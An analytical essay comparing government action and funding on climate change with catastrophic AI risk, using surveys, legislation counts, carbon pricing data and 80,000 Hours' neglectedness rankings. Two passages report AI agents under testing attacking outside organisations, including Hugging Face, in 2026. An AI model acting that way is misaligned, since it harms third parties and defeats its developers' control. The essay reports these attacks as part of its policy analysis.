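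The respondents were as divided as AI researchers are on the pace of development. About 32% leaned towards safety, 29% towards speed, and 38% wanted a balance. This can be consistent with the headline, because the 34 people behind the 61% make up only 31% of the full sample, about the same as the share who leaned towards safety.

The answers about institutions are more useful for judging neglect. Asked to choose the biggest gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, 59% of respondents named the speed of response, 48% named laws and regulations, and 38% named coordination between government and industry. In written comments, some described chronic under-investment in testing AI systems and a government that has to take companies' claims on trust. Respondents also rated testing as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, and about three-quarters gave it at least four out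 of five. If they are right that testing is both effective and underfunded, extra money for it would have a high return. The American centre that tests advanced models received $10 million for 2026.

These opinions may not be widely shared outside the sample. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. More than 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they don't represent security officials in general, many of whom may seldom think about AI. A larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same bias, although the report's foreword suggests that the sample size helped to prevent bias.

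The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of its staff called the findings "a wake up call for policymakers". Sponsorship doesn't make the answers false, and the institute published the detailed breakdown that shows how few people the headline figure is based on. But the sponsorship may help explain why the press release led with the 61% rather than the even split over speed and safety.

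On the other hand, officials would probably have been more worried if they had answered a month later. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lead author as saying that the survey closed just before news broke of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face.

### Neglect without indifference

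Leaders can care about a problem and still do little because they think voters won't support action. A 2025 study of delegates to the United Nations Environment Assembly, where governments set global environmental policy, found that delegates underestimated how willing the public is to pay for climate action.

Suppose a minister would introduce a carbon tax if at least half of voters backed it. Sixty percent do, but she believes only 40% do, so she drops the idea. Her colleagues see no minister proposing a carbon tax and conclude it is unpopular. Climate policy is then weaker than the minister and most voters want, although nobody involved is indifferent to climate change. A survey question about how serious she thinks climate change is would not reveal her mistake about voters.

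The remedy would also be different. Reliable polling might help a minister who already accepts that warming is dangerous, but more evidence of the danger would not. An experiment could test this by showing some politicians the true level of public support and comparing their votes with those of other politicians.

Some people who tell a pollster that they would pay for climate action may oppose a carbon tax once it appears on their bills. A politician who expects less support than the polls show may be sensibly allowing for this. Delegates to an environmental meeting are also unlikely to be typical of governments, since finance ministers usually have more say over taxes and budgets.

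Officials may similarly be keeping quiet about their support for AI regulation because each assumes that the others disagree. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that its respondents strongly supported mandatory regulation in anonymous answers, but that this has not led to widespread public calls for it.

The detailed answers suggest a simpler reason, which is that respondents disagreed about what form regulation should take. The question concerned AI in cybersecurity, and only 42 specialists answered that part of the survey. Of these, 93% wanted some regulatory standard, but no option had a majority: 36% preferred a mixture of federal and industry rules, 31% separate standards for each industry, and 26% mandatory federal requirements for all.

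## What governments have done

Governments' records on climate change and AI risk can be compared by how much lawmakers talk about each problem, what binding rules they have made, how much of the problem those rules cover, and whether anyone enforces them.

### Climate treaties and laws

Governments have met to discuss climate change at a UN summit almost every year since 1995. The November 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey, had a record 124,611 registered participants, according to *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah.

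The climate treaties set few binding limits on emissions. The 1992 convention committed its members to preventing dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limit on any country's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes nearly every country, but each chooses its own target. Members must submit a new plan every five years, and the agreement has no penalty for missing a target.

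Most binding rules are therefore national, and their number depends on the definition. The London School of Economics maintains the main database, and Grantham Research Institute's *Climate Change Laws of the World* listed over 1,500 climate laws in October 2025. Of these, 75 are framework laws, which often set long-term targets and require governments to report on progress. GLOBE Legislators' *GLOBE Climate Laws Briefing Note June 2025* (2025) cites the same database for more than 5,000 laws and policies, about 100 times the group's 1997 estimate of about 54. National Sustainability News' *Global rise in climate laws* gives a total of more than 9,000, which also includes documents that countries have sent to the UN.

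Some of these laws have real force. Courts increasingly treat climate action as a legal duty rather than a political choice, according to a Grantham review of litigation summarised by IISD, a sustainable development institute. But counting laws gives one that closes coal plants the same weight as one that sets up a committee.

### The price of carbon

A carbon price makes emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits. There are now 87 such policies, covering just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). Coverage has grown quickly since 2010, when only 7% of carbon dioxide emissions had a price, according to *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* (Ritchie and Rosado,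 2026).

The usual carbon price is lower than the average, and Ritchie and Rosado found that most schemes charge less than $10 a tonne. Western European prices of roughly $65–90 apply to about 5% of the world's emissions. Less than 0.5% of emissions are priced above $100, about the median published estimate of the damage a tonne causes. China's trading scheme covers about half of all priced emissions and charges around $10 in some sectors. A price of $10 adds about 2% to the cost of petrol, less than the ordinary variation from month to month.

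Many emitters don't pay the listed price. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, so charging $21 a tonne for 29% of those emissions would have raised about $350 billion, but governments collected $107 billion. Much of the difference probably comes from permits that governments gave away. A firm with free permits still has a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell unused permits, but it bears much less of the cost.

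Canada ended its federal fuel charge, a carbon tax, in April 2025. This was the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20% that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. Revenue from permit trading rose by 13%.

Governments also reduce emissions through vehicle standards and building codes, so some of the 71% of emissions without a price are still regulated. Oxford Sparks' *Climate policy strengthens globally, despite unprecedented contestation in the US and Europe* (2025) describes a survey of climate rules in 37 countries. The researchers found new and stronger policies in many parts of the world since 2024, especially in Asia and emerging markets.

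### What the policies add up to

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates each year how much the world would warm under existing policies and under countries' pledges. These estimates are more informative than a count of laws, because a weak law has little effect on them. The table shows the projected warming by 2100 in UNEP's last three Emissions Gap Reports. The earlier figures come from the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and the latest from the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

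| Scenario | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current policies continue | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Countries carry out their pledges in full | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

If countries also met their net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C. The 2.6°C projection is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, so there is a one-in-three chance of exceeding it even if every government keeps its promise.

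The yearly changes are a poor guide to what governments did. A change in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. In 2026 the gap between policies and pledges seemed to narrow, mainly because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and UNEP replaced the US pledge with a projection based on current US policies.

UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid passing 1.5°C. In its most ambitious remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require emissions to fall 18% below the 2025 level by 2030 and 45% below it by 2035. If fully implemented, the pledges would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035, which is between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by 2035. The scenario also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether that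 is possible.

Renewable power capacity has grown three times faster than expected since the Paris Agreement, and many of the more than 220 policies that UNEP reviewed have cut emissions, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). But climate policy has achieved much less than governments' own targets require.

### The American reversal and the Antalya summit

The United States has repealed more climate policy than any other large emitter in the past two years. In 2025, Congress repealed most of the climate measures in the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's main climate law, according to UNEP's report, quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency has weakened its rules on vehicles, power plants and methane, and has reversed its finding that greenhouse gases threaten human health.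 Many of these changes face challenges in court, so some may not last.

UNEP expects American emissions in 2030 to be almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than they would have been under the previous administration's policies. That is about 9% of the worldwide cut needed by 2030 in its most ambitious scenario. The effect on warming is about 0.1°C by 2100. The American government does not accept UNEP's analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, 70% of the increase among all countries whose emissions grew.

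The Antalya climate summit ended on 22 November without agreement on a proposed "pact", its main political text (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). The last draft did not explicitly mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in 2023 to move away from them. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, and the summit can adopt a text only by consensus (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026).

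Accounts differ on who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for a network that supports developing countries, blames the EU for threatening to walk out. But the EU was demanding a stronger text on fossil fuels, so the collapse doesn't show that every government had lost interest.

Other parts of the summit better show how much governments were willing to give up. They adopted 46 decisions, on subjects such as carbon markets and the management of climate funds. Talks on the programme for cutting emissions ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Governments had promised a year earlier to triple adaptation finance by 2035, but they could not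 agree on the starting figure. Pledges to the Adaptation Fund totalled about $50 million, or 4% of its minimum fundraising target for 2026–2029.

### How much lawmakers talk about AI

US lawmakers' interest in AI is recent and has grown fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. The number rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, jumped to 131 in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT, and was 102 in 2025. Over the same period, industry's share of the witnesses grew from 13% to 37% while academia's fell from 26% to 15%, so Congress now hears more from the companies it might regulate.

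Governments have also introduced more AI laws and regulations. Countries in the G20 group of large economies had no AI laws on record in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025. American states passed fewer than 10 in 2020 and 150 in 2025. US federal agencies and the White House issued one AI regulation in 2016 and 58 in 2025.

These totals are weak evidence of action on AI risk, because most of the measures concern AI in general. Stanford HAI sorts the congressional witnesses into 12 subjects, and catastrophic risk isn't one of them, although some of the testimony on general governance and national security probably touched on it. The state count includes any law whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". The 2025 laws include a ban on spreading fake intimate images, rules for mental health chatbots in Utah, and a Montana law that protects people's right to own and use computing power.

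Some of the 58 regulations remove rules. The White House issued 28 of them, and Stanford HAI's examples include orders to dismantle barriers to AI development, export American AI and teach AI in schools. Another order revoked President Biden's 2023 framework, which had required developers of advanced models to report to the government. American policy has become less cautious, even though the number of regulations rose from 1 to 58.

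### Rules aimed at catastrophic risk

A few rules do address AI risk directly. The most far-reaching is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025 it has required companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to publish certain information. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Four months is too short to judge how firmly it will do so.

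California passed its law, known as SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must disclose their safety procedures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a leading developer, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

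The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and linked some federal funding to states' cooperation. The order exempts some subjects, including child safety and data centres. Stanford HAI's list of exemptions does not include catastrophic risk, so the task force could challenge the state laws that matter most for AI risk.

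The US government's measures are voluntary. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. That month the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for discussing AI incidents. The agreement could matter a great deal if it leads to shared limits, since the two countries dominate the development of advanced models. So far it commits neither country to any limit, much as the 1992 climate convention set no limits on emissions.

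The rules in California and the EU cover most leading AI companies. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, and the EU's duties apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. It is less clear how far the EU's rules apply to models that a company is still testing or uses only internally. This could be an important gap, because the AI agents that attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 were being tested at the time. California's law does cover internal use, but mainly by making developers report their own risk assessments.

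The duties are also mild. They mostly require developers to assess, disclose and report, and they set no numerical limit on risk comparable to a cap on emissions. One reason is that regulators can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed way to measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. A company could follow its published safety procedures and still release a dangerous model.

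### From the first warning to the first rule

One way to compare government action on climate change and AI risk is to count the years between the first authoritative scientific warning and the first binding rule. The result depends on what counts as "authoritative" and "binding". The count here runs from the first major assessment by a government-commissioned expert panel to the first EU-wide law that imposed duties on companies because of the danger. Using EU law for both risks avoids comparing a small national measure with a law covering many countries.

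In 1979, at the request of the White House, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence on climate change and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. The EU began to cap emissions from power stations and heavy industry 26 years later, in 2005.

For AI, the starting point is May 2024, when a panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which governments had commissioned at a summit in Britain, published an interim report on the safety of advanced AI. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply 15 months later, in August 2025. The report did not prompt these duties, since the European Parliament had already approved the AI Act in March 2024. The report was also a weaker warning than the 1979 warning about climate change, because it recorded deep disagreement among experts about whether people could lose control of AI.

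Other reasonable choices give very different answers.

| From | To | Climate change | AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First panel assessment requested by a government | First EU-wide duties | 26 years (1979–2005) | About 1 year (2024–2025) |
| First panel assessment requested by a government | First national rule | 11 years (1979–1990) | The rule came first (2023) |
| First international assessment | First EU-wide duties | 15 years (1990–2005) | About 1 year (2024–2025) |
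| Early warning by prominent scientists | First EU-wide duties | 40 years (1965–2005) | 65 years (1960–2025) |

The national rules in the second row are Finland's carbon tax of 1990 and Biden's reporting requirement of October 2023. The climate count in the third row starts with the IPCC's first report. In the last row, the climate warning came from President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers, and the AI warning came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in *Science* that machines might pursue purposes people had not really intended.

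On three of the four measures, governments acted much sooner on AI than on climate change. The last row shows the opposite, but it is the least fair comparison. Carbon dioxide was already building up in 1965 and governments could have taxed it, whereas no machine in 1960 could have caused the harm that Wiener described, so a law would have had little to regulate.

Early rules can be weak, though. Finland's carbon tax began at about €1 a tonne. The EU's emissions trading scheme issued so many permits at first that their price fell almost to zero in 2007. Twenty years after the scheme began, less than a third of the world's emissions had a carbon price. If AI rules took as long to spread, they would reach the same point in 2045. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. Governments could therefore act faster on AI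 than they did on climate change and still be too late.

### Two ways to read the record

On a favourable reading, governments have learned from climate change. They have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk before any catastrophe and while experts still disagreed about how likely one is. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI, which could do for AI what the IPCC does for climate change. One regulator can already fine most of the leading developers.

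A less favourable reading is that governments are promoting AI while avoiding laws on its main risk. Most AI laws concern other harms, such as fake images, and the US federal government has tried to restrain the states that went further. Its contracts and grants for AI were about $5.9 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, nearly 600 times the annual budget of the American centre that tests advanced models. The number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia grew from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

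The spending is weaker evidence for this reading than the content of the rules. The $5.9 billion includes grants for research that merely uses AI, and a government can promote a technology while regulating it, as governments do with aircraft and medicines. Outside the EU, binding duties on advanced models mostly concern disclosure, and the federal government relies on companies' promises.

Both readings may be partly right, because weak rules are easier to pass. Governments have rarely attempted AI rules that would burden their countries as much as an effective carbon tax, for example by slowing their progress against rivals. The speed with which governments passed the first AI laws is therefore weak evidence that they would pass more burdensome ones as quickly.

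## Where extra effort does the most good

The career advice group 80,000 Hours ranks world problems by how much good one more person could do by working on each. In the version of its list reprinted by Small Wars Journal (2026) in January, power-seeking AI systems came first and climate change came ninth and last. The argument for this order is that the stakes of AI risk are similar to or larger than those of climate change, but far fewer resources go to it, so an additional dollar or career would do more good there.

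### The argument for AI

80,000 Hours' *Climate change* argues that even extreme warming would leave survivors. If people burned all the fossil fuel they could extract, the planet might warm by about 7°C, or by 13°C if a disputed feedback from disappearing clouds occurred. One expert guessed that 13°C would kill hundreds of millions of people through drought and failed harvests, but much of the land would stay habitable. 80,000 Hours therefore puts the chance of climate change directly causing human extinction below 1 in 1,000,000. Its guess rises to about 1 in 10,000 when it includes the wars and other dangers that warming might worsen.

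80,000 Hours thinks the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century is plausibly 1% or more, and perhaps above 10%. Even 1% is 100 times its highest guess for climate change, though this somewhat overstates the gap because the AI figure also includes catastrophes that wouldn't kill everyone. A reader who accepts these guesses and cares mainly about humanity's survival would prioritise AI risk even if both problems had the same budget.

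Critics doubt the climate guess. *Updated climate change problem profile* (2019) notes that little quantitative research exists on warming of 4°C or more, so the lack of evidence for a collapse may be partly due to a lack of studies. 80,000 Hours replies that AI forecasts are at least as uncertain, and that scientists have put much more effort into modelling the climate. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't make either guess reliable.

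The difference in resources strengthens the case for AI. The first people to work on a problem can choose the easiest useful projects, so the 100th person usually achieves more than the 100,000th. 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top group of problems in October 2024, partly because annual climate finance had nearly doubled in a few years. Another reason was that the warming expected by 2100 under existing policies had fallen from about 3.9°C in 2014 to about 2.7°C in 2024. The organisation's *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) then merged its separate groups into a single ranking.

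80,000 Hours wants governments and donors to spend more on climate change, and it acknowledges that climate work is probably more tractable than AI safety. Emissions are easy to measure, and past successes show what works. German subsidies, for example, helped cut the price of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020. But 80,000 Hours judges that the advantage in tractability is too small to outweigh the differences in scale and neglectedness.

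### The scores behind the ranking

80,000 Hours used to publish numerical scores, and it gave climate change 2 out of 12 for neglectedness and 20 overall. The scale was logarithmic, with every two points representing a factor of ten. A critic who writes as mchr3k proposed raising the neglectedness score to 6, then settled on 4, for an overall score of 24. On that scale, the change from 20 to 24 would make the next hour of climate work 100 times as valuable, though the discussion of *Climate Change Is Neglected By EA* describes it as "a fairly modest increase".

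The two sides agreed that AI should rank above climate change, but disagreed on the rest of the order. In *All of mchr3k's Comments + Replies*, when another reader asked what the new score implied, mchr3k accepted that extra work on climate change would do less good than extra work on AI, but slightly more than work on biosecurity or farmed animal welfare, and much more than work on nuclear security or global health. The reader called this "a pretty big disagreement with 80,000 Hours".

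The current 80,000 Hours profile has verbal ratings instead of scores, and some of its figures are old. It puts spending on AI risk at $10–50 million a year and climate spending at over $640 billion, at least 12,800 times as much. The comparison of all recorded money for 2025 gives a ratio of at most 3,500. 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AI and stopped actively investigating unrelated problems, so its views on climate change will probably become more dated.

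80,000 Hours' estimates of how many people work on AI risk depend on which work it includes. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks of all kinds, about as many as work for the Nature Conservancy, a large environmental charity. If the true number is 3,000, renewable energy has about 5,400 times as many workers as AI safety, rather than 14,700 times.

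### The break-even sum

If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar spent on a problem is proportional to the problem's stakes divided by its current funding. If the two problems are also equally tractable and climate work has 21 times the funding, the next dollar does more good there only if the stakes of climate change are more than 21 times those of AI risk.

Deaths give a rough way to compare the stakes of climate change and AI risk. 80,000 Hours cites a study by Daniel Bressler that projects 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the planet warms by 4.1°C and 9 million if it warms by 2.4°C. There are about 8 billion people alive, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. That is close to Bressler's higher figure and about nine times his lower one.

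The table shows how likely AI would have to be to kill everyone for the next dollar to do as much good on AI risk as on climate change. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower should prefer climate work.

| Resources compared | Climate's resources as a multiple of AI safety's | Break-even chance if warming kills 83 million | Break-even chance if warming kills 9 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, including industry | 14,700 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 13 million |
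| All recorded money | 3,500 | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 3.1 million |
| Philanthropy in 2025 | 21 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Philanthropy in 2026, lowest ratio | 3.2 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 2,800 |

The figure in the last row is $6 billion, the low end of 80,000 Hours' range for climate philanthropy, divided by the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for AI safety in 2026.

The choice of ratio moves the break-even point by a factor of about 4,600. Suppose a donor expects warming to kill 83 million people and puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 1 in 10,000. She should give to AI safety according to the first two rows, but to climate work according to the last two. If she puts the chance at 1%, she should give to AI safety according to every row.

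None of these ratios suits every donor. The first two count all solar installers and electric cars, which makes giving elsewhere look better, though few donors were planning to pay for either. The last two divide the whole harm from warming by donations alone, which leaves out what governments and companies are doing to reduce it.

The death counts are also rough. Bressler counted only heat-related deaths, leaving out floods, crop failures and civil unrest. His most extreme scenario has nearly 300 million deaths. The AI figure leaves out catastrophes short of extinction. It also gives no weight to the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out, and counting them would strengthen the case for work on AI risk.

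### When one problem is easier than the other

The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that the two problems are equally tractable. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources spent on a problem might solve 10–100% of it if progress is easy, and perhaps 1% if progress is slow. If progress is easy on climate change and slow on AI risk, climate work is 10 to 100 times as tractable. With equal stakes, that difference could outweigh a budget ratio of 21, but not one of 3,500.

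A small budget may be a sign of low tractability, because funders may have looked at a problem and found nothing worth paying for. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that most respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, and that some people think nobody can reduce the risk much without stopping AI development. It points to a long list of approaches that researchers are trying, but the list is not evidence that they will work.

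80,000 Hours argues that some problems get little money because markets and elections neglect future generations, who can neither buy things nor vote. This does little to explain low spending on a danger that could arrive within a decade, because such a danger threatens today's voters too. A better explanation for AI is that the danger is new. Grants have grown quickly as AI systems have become more capable, which would be surprising if experienced funders had already studied the problem and given up.

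Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, has proposed defining tractability instead as the share of a problem that one more dollar would solve. This removes a redundancy in the 80,000 Hours formula. Anyone who knew the size of the budget and the effect of increasing it by 10% would already know what an extra dollar achieves and wouldn't need a separate score for neglectedness.

Under the Founders Pledge definition, neglectedness is one of several influences on tractability. Others include political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem, and how many parties have to cooperate. An analyst first ranks problems by dividing each one's importance by its present resources, then judges whether the other influences are strong enough to change the ranking. For climate change and AI, the analyst would start with a ratio from the table and ask whether measurable emissions and proven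 technology are enough to change which problem ranks higher.

This method discourages people from adding up scores mechanically, but it still assumes diminishing returns. It also requires analysts to judge how solvable a problem is without considering its current funding, which is difficult when they know the budget.

### Judging resources against what a problem requires

One critic compared the argument from neglectedness to refusing to join an army in wartime because it already has plenty of soldiers. On this view, the decision to join should depend on whether the army has enough soldiers to win. Work on climate change receives $2 trillion a year, which is still far from enough.

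The army analogy works best for problems where success is all or nothing. If an army will lose without another 10,000 soldiers, the last recruits may matter more than the first. Climate change is mostly a matter of degree, although tipping points are a partial exception. Each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided reduces the damage, even if governments miss their targets. A large shortfall shows that plenty of useful work remains, but it doesn't show how much of that work another dollar would fund.

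80,000 Hours has its own way of taking needs into account. It suggests imagining the ideal allocation of the world's resources and asking which problems are furthest from it. The answer then depends on who sets the ideal:

- Mitigation finance in 2024 was about 24% of what a 1.5°C path requires.
- Recorded AI safety funding in 2025 was about 0.2% of Jones's benchmark of 1% of American GDP.
- The same funding was more than 60% of the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley budget for AI.

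AI safety is much further from its ideal budget than climate change is by Jones's benchmark, but climate change is further away by Shulman and Thornley's figure, which they don't claim is optimal. Comparing budgets with need therefore can't settle the question until economists agree much more closely on how much AI safety needs.

### Small grants and large budgets

A large budget can make a small grant more valuable if the grant changes how other people spend. Suppose a $10 million campaign persuades governments to move 0.1% of the world's climate finance, or $2 billion, to projects that cut twice as much carbon per dollar. If climate finance totaled only $2 billion, the same success would move $2 million, less than the campaign cost. For this kind of work, returns rise with the size of the existing budget, whereas logarithmic returns imply that they fall.

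80,000 Hours itself claims that a well-chosen $10 donation could cut emissions by more than you would by halving your own carbon footprint, which saves 2–10 tonnes a year. That would put the cost below $5 a tonne. If the social cost of carbon is $185 a tonne, each dollar would prevent at least $37 of damage. Such estimates are hard to check because the best donations pay for advocacy and innovation. If a group campaigns for a clean-energy law and the law passes, nobody can observe whether it would have passed anyway.

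AI safety campaigners also have large budgets to influence. If they persuaded Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to move 0.1% of their planned capital spending for 2026 into safety, they would raise $725 million, more than all philanthropic grants for AI safety in 2025. The chance to influence large budgets is a good reason not to dismiss climate work because the field is already large, but it favours climate change over AI only if governments and energy companies are easier to persuade than AI companies, or if better spending on climate does more good.

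Donors can also look for neglected work within a crowded field, because the $2 trillion spent on climate change is spread unevenly. Land use receives far less money than transport for each tonne of emissions it could avoid. 80,000 Hours considers clean energy technology neglected relative to its importance, and says few researchers study how climate change interacts with other catastrophic risks.

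But anyone can make a cause look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. Suppose a charity can help any of a million poor people equally well, and has already helped half of them. A fundraiser could pick one person who has received nothing and call "helping Amina" a completely neglected cause. Its ratio of stakes to resources would be infinite, yet helping Amina would do no more good than helping her neighbour. A small budget within a larger field is useful evidence only if there is a separate reason to think the work is promising, such as a low cost per tonne.

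People can also look for neglected problems within AI risk. According to 80,000 Hours, only a handful of people work on preventing small groups from using AI to seize power.

### New fields and future money

With logarithmic returns, the first dollar always does the most good. In practice, a field may need a minimum size before anyone in it can achieve much, so returns could rise before they fall. A lone researcher has no colleagues to spot mistakes and may have no employer. 80,000 Hours warns of this problem in what it calls emerging challenges, such as working out whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. Some of these fields have only dozens of full-time workers, and newcomers can do harm by leading a young field in the wrong direction.

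It also believes that the pioneers of AI safety had an outsized influence because almost nobody else was working on it. Both claims can be true if a few pioneers achieve a great deal and most achieve little. But successful fields are easier to remember than failed ones, so the example of AI safety probably makes pioneering look better than it is. The objection applies less to AI safety today, which has more than 1,000 workers and many established organisations.

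This year's budget can also be misleading if funding is going to grow a lot, as Coefficient Giving's AI teams expect. If AI safety received $6 billion a year and climate finance stayed at $2.1 trillion, total recorded funding for climate would be about 350 times that for AI safety, down from about 3,500 times. A donor who expects this should treat AI safety as ten times less neglected than its 2025 budget suggests.

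Early money may still be worth more than later money. It can pay to train researchers whom later donors will want to fund, and it may be the only money that helps if dangerous AI systems arrive soon. Climate funding could change too, and 80,000 Hours expects warming to attract more attention as it gets worse.

Timing also matters for careers. Johannes Ackva, who makes climate grants, told 80,000 Hours that much of the world's climate policy, technology and emissions path could be set within the next 10–15 years. Most people need about a decade in a field to become influential, so today's students may arrive after the best opportunities have passed. This applies at least as strongly to AI if it reaches broadly human-level abilities within the next decade, which 80,000 Hours thinks is possible.

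### Neglect within AI safety

The shortages within a field change as money arrives. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States.

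In essays written for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent more than money. If they are right, someone choosing a career may be able to help more than a donor can, because an extra grant achieves little without a suitable applicant, while a skilled applicant could use money that would otherwise go unspent. AI safety could then still be neglected, with too few skilled people working on it, even though its funding had become fairly generous.

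The respondents also disagreed that stopping AI systems from taking over is always the most neglected work. On balance they slightly favoured spending less on it, while 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on stopping people from using AI to seize power. The overall preference for spending less on preventing AI takeover came almost entirely from respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032.

A critic objected that the organisers had selected people who already shared a set of ideas, and had given them essays promoting some of the priorities attendees later endorsed. One organiser accepted that the summit had a particular outlook, but said many attendees had probably formed their opinions earlier. The question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed that more for one area meant less for another, while others may have wanted more for everything. The poll is therefore good evidence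 that priorities have shifted among one well-connected group, but weak evidence that technical research has enough money.

### The case for neither

The next dollar might do more good if it were spent on something other than climate change or AI risk. 80,000 Hours reports that some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. At that price, $1 billion would save about 333,000 lives, although the cost per life would probably rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out. To save as many people alive today in expectation, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 24,000.

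Nobody has measured whether it could. Shulman and Thornley's proposals offer a rough guide. The whole package would cost up to $400 billion and prevent at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, or one for every $80,000. If the AI part, costing $10 billion, supplied a third of the benefit, it would prevent one death for every $6,000. On these guesses, global health is the better choice for someone who counts only present lives, but the AI figure is so uncertain that AI could easily be the better choice. Counting future generations would favour AI by a wide margin.

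80,000 Hours says global health might top its list if it gave no special weight to future generations, animals or the prospect of transformative AI. If it set aside only future generations and animals and still expected such AI as soon as 2030, it thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top. Its ranking therefore depends at least as much on forecasts about AI as on concern for the distant future.

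Bill Gates compared spending on health with spending on climate in an October 2025 memo, shortly before that year's UN climate summit. He argued that climate change is a serious problem but will not end civilisation, and that governments should judge their efforts by how much they improve people's lives, instead of focusing mainly on temperature. He considers health and prosperity the best defence poor countries have against a warmer climate.

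Critics, including the climate scientist Michael Mann, replied that warming is one of the gravest threats to poor countries. Another objection is that the choice is false, because money taken from climate programmes wouldn't necessarily pay for vaccines. Recent cuts to rich countries' aid budgets show that both causes can lose money at once.

Gates's argument is most convincing for aid to the poorest countries, where a ministry may have to choose between a clinic and a solar farm. It has little bearing on whether a rich country should tax its own emissions, which would raise money that could pay for clinics. Health and climate work also overlap. According to 80,000 Hours, the Gates Foundation has said that eradicating malaria may be one of the most cost-effective ways to adapt to climate change.

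Other critics think that work on speculative dangers from AI takes money from work on the harms it already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. Experiments suggest that warnings of catastrophe don't make people less worried about present harms, but organizations have limited budgets. For example, 80,000 Hours gave up most of its research on other problems when it turned to AI.

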